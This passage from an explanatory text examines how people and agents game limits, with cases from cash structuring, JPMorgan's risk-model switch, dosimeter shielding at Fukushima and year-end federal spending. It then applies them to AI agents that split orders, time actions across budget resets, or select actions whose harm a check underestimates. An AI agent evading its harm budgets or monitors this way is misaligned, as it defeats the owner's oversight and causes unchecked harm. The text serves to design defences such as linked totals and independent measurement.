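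A higher fine may lead a contractor to hide a breach rather than avoid it. Suppose going over the limit would earn a contractor an extra $10,000, the fine is $4,000, and disguising the excess costs $5,000, including the risk of getting caught. The contractor goes over openly and keeps $6,000. If the fine rises to $20,000, the contractor does better by hiding the excess and keeping $5,000. To prevent the hidden breach, the regulator has to make the disguise more expensive or easier to detect.

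### Splitting cash deposits

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. Banks can still accept the cash, but the report is enough to deter someone who wants to hide money. Banks add up a customer's transactions within a single day, so two deposits of $6,000 on Monday lead to a report. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) explains in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) that deposits of $9,900 on different days don't lead to a report.

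The law covers this gap by making it a crime, called structuring, to split up transactions in order to avoid the reports that banks must file on large ones. The government has to show that a person split up transactions, knew about the reporting requirement, and meant to avoid it, but not that the money came from crime.

The Treasury set the line in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the US Congress's audit office, found that the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and that an inflation-adjusted line would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in each year since 2014. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (September 2026) reported that the Treasury was considering a higher line and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer. A higher line would spare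 many ordinary businesses, but people could still split deposits to stay below it.

### Changing the measure

In the first four months of 2012, JPMorgan's London office broke its risk limits 330 times, or about four times per trading day, according to Mother Jones' *I Can't Keep This Going* (2013). The office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that pay out depending on whether borrowers default. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams (2013), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) says that staff routinely reported the breaches, and that the bank largely ignored them or ended them by raising the limit.

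The subcommittee found that analysts had judged the office's existing value-at-risk (VaR) model too conservative, and that the office hurriedly adopted a new one in late January 2012, while it was over its VaR limit. The new model roughly halved the reported VaR.

The stock trader in the section on trading firms had a $2 million VaR limit, which allowed a position of $43 million. If a new model halves the estimate of the stock's standard deviation, the same limit allows $86 million. If the old estimate was right, a position that size has a true VaR of $4 million, twice the limit, but every report shows the trader in compliance. Demos, a US think tank, says JPMorgan's traders used the extra room to add risk instead of reducing it.

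Changing a risk model can be legitimate, since some model errors overstate risk. According to Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), the bank gave the impression that its model change was an honest mistake, and it went back to the old model after the losses. The post argues that the bank knew the new model would let the office take bigger risks. The timing counts against the bank, because an office that is over its limit has a strong reason to look for errors that overstate risk and no reason to look for errors that understate it. Even if every correction is genuine, correcting only the errors that overstate risk will leave the estimate too low.

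Demos says that best practice is to run a new model alongside the old one for several months. To prevent gaming, the firm would also have to keep enforcing the old model's figure during that time. This delays the switch to a better model and may force a desk that was never really over its limit to sell.

### Lead covers at Fukushima

On December 1, 2011, a subcontractor's supervisor at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant told workers to put lead covers over their dosimeters. TEPCO, the plant's operator, reported that five of the nine workers there that day did so (*Results of investigation on inappropriate APD usage during restoration work*, 2012). The Asahi Shimbun reported that the 3 mm thick covers lowered the readings by about 30% (*Lead shields masked radiation readings up to 30%*).

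The lead covers were meant to keep the workers' recorded doses below the annual limit. In a recording quoted by Common Dreams (2012), an executive of the subcontractor told the workers, "Unless we hide it with lead, exposure will max out and we cannot work." *TEPCO subcontractor used lead to fake dosimeter readings at Fukushima plant* reported that, according to workers, he also threatened them with the loss of their jobs and of any chance of work at other nuclear plants. The executive denied that the covers had any real effect.

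If a worker wore such a cover all year, a recorded dose of 50 mSv would mean a true dose of 50/0.7, or about 71 mSv. An alarm set at 3 mSv would also sound late, at a true dose of 4.3 mSv. TEPCO found that the workers used the covers on only one day, so their extra dose was probably small.

The follow-up investigations show how hard it is to find such cases. TEPCO's *Survey results regarding APD usage* (2012) reports that all 1,061 managers and team leaders surveyed, from TEPCO and its contractors, said they had not seen, discussed or received instructions for any misuse of dosimeters. Their answers are weak evidence because they held the same kind of position as the supervisor who had given the order.

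Workers carried a glass badge, which measures the total dose over a month, as well as an electronic dosimeter. In *The results of the survey on the conduct of radiation exposure dose* (2012), Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare compared the two devices in 1,813 cases with monthly doses of at least 5 mSv. The electronic dosimeter read at least 20% lower than the badge in 57 of them. The ministry then interviewed workers and radiation managers about the largest gaps and found no further tampering. Some badges had recorded doses that the electronic dosimeters missed, for example while workers commuted in a contaminated car or waited in an office after handing in their dosimeters. Other gaps probably arose because the two devices respond differently to the direction of the radiation.

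The ministry proposed a review whenever the two readings differ by more than 20%, which is about twice the standard deviation of the gaps. If the gaps are normally distributed around zero, roughly 3% of readings without tampering (about 60 of the 1,813) would trigger a review. The check would probably miss a repeat of the original case, because a worker who uses a cover for one shift, which accounts for a tenth of the month's dose, lowers the monthly reading by only 3%.

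The ministry also compared doses with the amounts employers had planned for each job. This screen was almost useless because about 98% of the 17,148 readings were less than half the planned dose. Employers had planned for far higher doses than the work required, so a suspiciously low reading didn't stand out. High reservations in a spending budget can hide underreporting in the same way.

### Spending what is left

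Suppose the office's agent keeps $300 of its monthly budget in reserve in case the printer breaks. On the last day of the month, the printer still works. If unspent money expires at midnight, a $300 rug that is worth $50 to the office is better than nothing, so the agent buys it.

Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found this pattern in US federal agencies, most of which must return unspent money when the fiscal year ends on September 30. Contract spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. The data cover 14.6 million contracts worth $2.6 trillion from 2004 to 2009.

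A rush isn't necessarily wasteful, since an agency could save up useful purchases for September. To test whether it was, the researchers looked at ratings of major information technology projects. Among projects that began in the last week, 25.79% had one of the two lowest ratings, compared with 3.04% of the others, according to the American Economic Association's summary.

In an earlier version of the paper, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) considered other explanations. One was that the least capable officials also leave their contracts until September. When the researchers compared projects from the same contracting office, the year-end projects still had lower ratings, by about as much as before. Another was that the agencies' chief information officers, whose judgments drive the result, marked projects down because they remembered the rush. The gap was similar among officers who had joined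 the agency recently. The separate ratings for cost and schedule showed no clear difference, so the finding has the weakness of depending on the officers' judgment. However, those ratings are less informative because agencies could reset their cost and schedule targets after missing them.

This is a borderline case of gaming. The agencies stayed within their spending limits and bought things they were allowed to buy. But Congress sets a budget to pay for what an agency needs, and some of this money went on purchases worth less than they cost. An agency may also fear that unspent money will look like a lack of need and lead to a smaller budget next year.

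Using up what remains of an annual budget is worse when the budget is for harm rather than money. Leftover money at least buys something, but an employer who schedules avoidable radiation work in December because workers have dose left gains little and exposes them for no good reason. A dose limit alone allows this, but the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable rules it out.

### Moving actions across a reset

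The federal fiscal year ends three hours later on the West Coast than on the East Coast. A former procurement officer there told Liebman and Mahoney that every September 30, at 9 p.m. Pacific time, someone would call from the East Coast to ask whether he could spend anything before midnight. The contract data fit this story. On the last day of the fiscal year, spending in the Pacific time zone on contracts below $100,000 was 75% higher. Spending did not jump for larger contracts, which get more oversight, or for small contracts earlier in the last week.

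The East Coast offices were using up money before a reset, but an agent can also spread a harmful plan over several resets so that no single period exceeds its budget. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulated fleet, attackers who spread their actions over three budget periods got 72% of the campaign through, even though each period stayed within its budget. The researchers also tried a single budget for the whole stretch, set at 1.5 times the company's tolerance. Depending on the case, it either stopped the fleet altogether or made no difference.

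### What carries over to trained agents

Unlike most people who game a limit, a trained agent can do so without knowing or intending it. If large orders often fail the check and small ones pass, training that rewards completed purchases will favor small orders. The structuring law's test of intent would be hard to apply to such an agent, so its owner has to rely on checks that work whatever the reason for the split.

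An agent that learns only to stay under a limit has no reason to leave any of it unused. The price-adjustment method described in the section on expected totals lowers the price on harm whenever harm is below the limit, so if more harm brings more reward, the method pushes the agent up to the limit. If training episodes end when the budget does, the agent gains nothing from leftover budget, just as a federal agency gains nothing from annual funds left unspent when the fiscal year ends on September 30.

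The more serious problem is that an agent choosing among many actions will tend to pick those whose harm the check underestimates. Suppose every candidate action really causes $10 of harm, and the estimates are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of $2. The candidates are equally useful, so the agent picks the one with the lowest charge:

| Candidates per choice | Average charge of the one chosen | Actions that fit in a $100 budget | True harm |
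|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | 10 | $100 |
| 10 | $6.92 | 14 | $140 |
| 1,000 | $3.52 | 28 | $280 |

The recorded total never exceeds $100. The agent hasn't lied about or hidden anything, and it may not know that the estimates are wrong. It causes harm because it searches well, so a more capable agent with the same check would cause more. Wang's requirement that charges be right for the actions an agent selects fails here because the agent uses the charges to select its actions.

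If the true harms also vary, the owner can correct for some of this. Let μ be the average harm of all candidates and ρ the share of the variation in estimates that reflects real differences in harm. If harms and errors are both normally distributed, the expected harm of an action with estimate *ĥ* is

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid \hat h] = \mu + \rho\,(\hat h - \mu)$$

With the average μ at $10 and ρ at one half, an action with an estimate of $4 has an expected harm of $7, so the check should charge that amount. In the table, ρ is zero because all the variation in the estimates is error, and the right charge is always $10. The correction works as long as the pool of candidates stays the same. An agent that learns to invent actions with low estimates changes the pool, so the owner then has to measure μ and ρ again.

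The arithmetic is much more certain than how often trained agents do this in practice. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated agents that split orders, mislabel them or wait for a reset. But the researchers programmed those tactics in, so the results don't show whether a trained agent would discover them. Measuring that would require training agents under a budget with known errors in its charges, then comparing the true harm of the actions they choose with that of a random sample of actions.

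### Shared accounts and rolling windows

The most direct remedy for splitting is to add linked actions together, so that two $450 orders for one desk count as $900. Deciding which actions are linked is the hard part. Even the fairly simple rule for adding up cash within a day causes trouble, and GAO recommended that the Treasury's financial-crimes office simplify and clarify it.

A rolling window catches actions that an agent spreads over several days, and it has no reset date to exploit. But it also flags legitimate activity. A restaurant that deposits $2,500 in cash every working day stays well below $10,000 a day but deposits about $52,500 a month. A 30-day threshold of $10,000 would trigger constant reports about the restaurant. Raising it to $60,000 would prevent those reports, but would also let someone deposit $59,000 at once without a report unless the daily threshold stayed in place.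 Using both thresholds is better than using either alone, although a patient person can still stay below both.

### Measurement outside the agent's control

A lead cover works only if the worker controls the dosimeter and nobody looks at it. After the incident, TEPCO planned surprise inspections and protective suits with a transparent chest, so that others could see the dosimeter. According to TEPCO's *Evaluation results of the countermeasures for increasing APD visibility from the outside* (2012), the suits were for work with alarm settings of 3 mSv or more.

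A second measurement helps most if the same person can't alter both. At Fukushima, many contractors let workers look after their own glass badges and take them home, which caused some of the false alarms and would have made tampering easier. For an AI agent, the charge can be taken from the payment service or the model provider rather than from the agent's own log. A bank can likewise give control of its risk model to people whose pay doesn't depend on the trades. These safeguards add cost and delay, and someone has to investigate when the two figures differ.

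However, independent measurement doesn't prevent selection. If estimates of harm are too low for some kinds of action, an agent can favor those actions without tampering with the estimator.

### Rising prices and safety margins

Instead of letting harm cost nothing until the line, the owner can set a price that rises as the budget runs down. If the price per unit of harm is *p*(*u*) when the running total is *u*, an action that adds *h* to a total of *C* costs

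$$\int_C^{C+h} p(u)\,du$$

Splitting an action doesn't change its total price, because the pieces cover the same stretch of the budget. Suppose the budget is 100 units of harm and the price rises steadily from zero to $10 a unit. An order that brings $6 of value per unit of harm passes at first but fails once more than 60 units are used. The agent then leaves the last 40 units for better orders, and doesn't use them if none appear. A hard stop at 100 is still necessary, since a valuable enough order would pass at any of these prices.

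A rising price has two drawbacks. Whether the agent accepts an order depends on when it arrives, so the agent may refuse a good order late in the month after accepting a worse one early on. The agent also has a reason to understate harm throughout the month, because every unit it hides reduces what it is charged. Under a sharp limit, hiding harm gains the agent nothing if the total never gets near the limit. Prices therefore require more reliable measurement of harm than limits do.

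A safety margin is simpler. If readings can be up to 30% too low, a working limit of 35 mSv keeps the true dose at or below 50 mSv. But it also takes away 30% of the allowance, even from honest workers. And if workers lose their jobs at 35 mSv, they have as much reason to hide their dose near that limit as they had near 50 mSv.

A margin reduces gaming only if crossing the working limit has milder consequences. According to the ministry's survey, general construction firms at Fukushima could move workers close to their limit to jobs with less radiation or to ordinary building work. Nuclear service companies found this harder because their workers had few jobs outside nuclear plants, so they rotated staff between sites across the country. An employer that can move workers to other jobs has less to gain from a false reading. For an AI agent, the milder consequence could be needing a person's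 approval for each further order.

### Carrying over unused budget

Letting agencies keep unspent money removes the reason to waste it. The US Department of Justice has special permission to do this for information technology and related projects. Liebman and Mahoney (2013) compared the share of each year's spending that fell in the last week:

| | Information technology | Other spending |
|---|---|---|
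| Department of Justice | 3.4% | 9.3% |
| Other agencies | 12.1% | 8.5% |

The department had the usual rush for its other spending, so a general difference in how well it plans can't easily explain the gap. The evidence on quality is much weaker, because the data include only one last-week project from the department. That project had the highest rating of the department's 15 projects.

The researchers then fitted a model of agencies' spending to the data. In the model, agencies that could carry over all their unspent money would get the same value from a budget 13% smaller. Two extra months to spend the money would bring 66% of the full gain, and four would bring 90%. These gains depend on Congress not cutting the next budget by the amount carried over, because an agency that expects such a cut will still spend everything. Agencies have some reason to expect one, since a senator publicly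 criticized the Justice Department for keeping its unspent money.

Carrying over unused allowance is riskier for harm than for money. An agent that causes no harm for eleven months could use a whole year's allowance in the twelfth, which is dangerous if the limit is meant to prevent large losses in a short time. A cap on the amount carried over, like the capacity of a token bucket, keeps the possible burst small. Carry-over also makes sense only if the owner has a reason to use the saved allowance later. Money that an office doesn't spend in March may be useful in April, but there is seldom a good reason to save unused radiation allowance for a larger dose later.

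### Reviewing patterns near the limit

Investigators can also look for totals that repeatedly fall just below a limit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) did this with bank deposits to find "structuring", which means splitting up transactions to avoid a reporting threshold, and seized money mainly because of the pattern. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reviewed a random sample of the IRS's structuring cases from 2012 to 2014. Its auditors could identify the source of the money in 278 cases. The source was legal in 252 of these (91%), and only 21 of the 252 involved a tax violation. The government kept $17.1 million from the other 231 cases.

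Many of the owners may have split their deposits to avoid a report, which is illegal even when the money was earned lawfully, so these figures don't show that the pattern was wrong 91% of the time. But the program was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and the pattern was a poor guide for doing that. The sample also contains only cases that ended in a seizure, so it can't show how many people with similar deposits had innocent reasons.

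False alarms are hard to avoid when gaming is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 agents are splitting orders to avoid a check, and a review flags 90% of them along with 2% of the honest agents. It flags 90 agents correctly and 1,998 wrongly, so only about 4% of the flags are correct.

The damage from those false alarms depends on what follows them. The IRS generally seized the money before interviewing the owner. Owners gave realistic explanations in 54 of the cases, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that investigators had considered the explanations. In October 2014 the IRS stopped seizing legal money for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. Investigations with civil seizures for structuring fell from 171 in the fiscal year ending that September to 22 in the next. Japan's ministry interviewed people before drawing conclusions. It found no more lead covers, but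 it did find poorly managed badges, faulty data and some alarms set too high to be useful.
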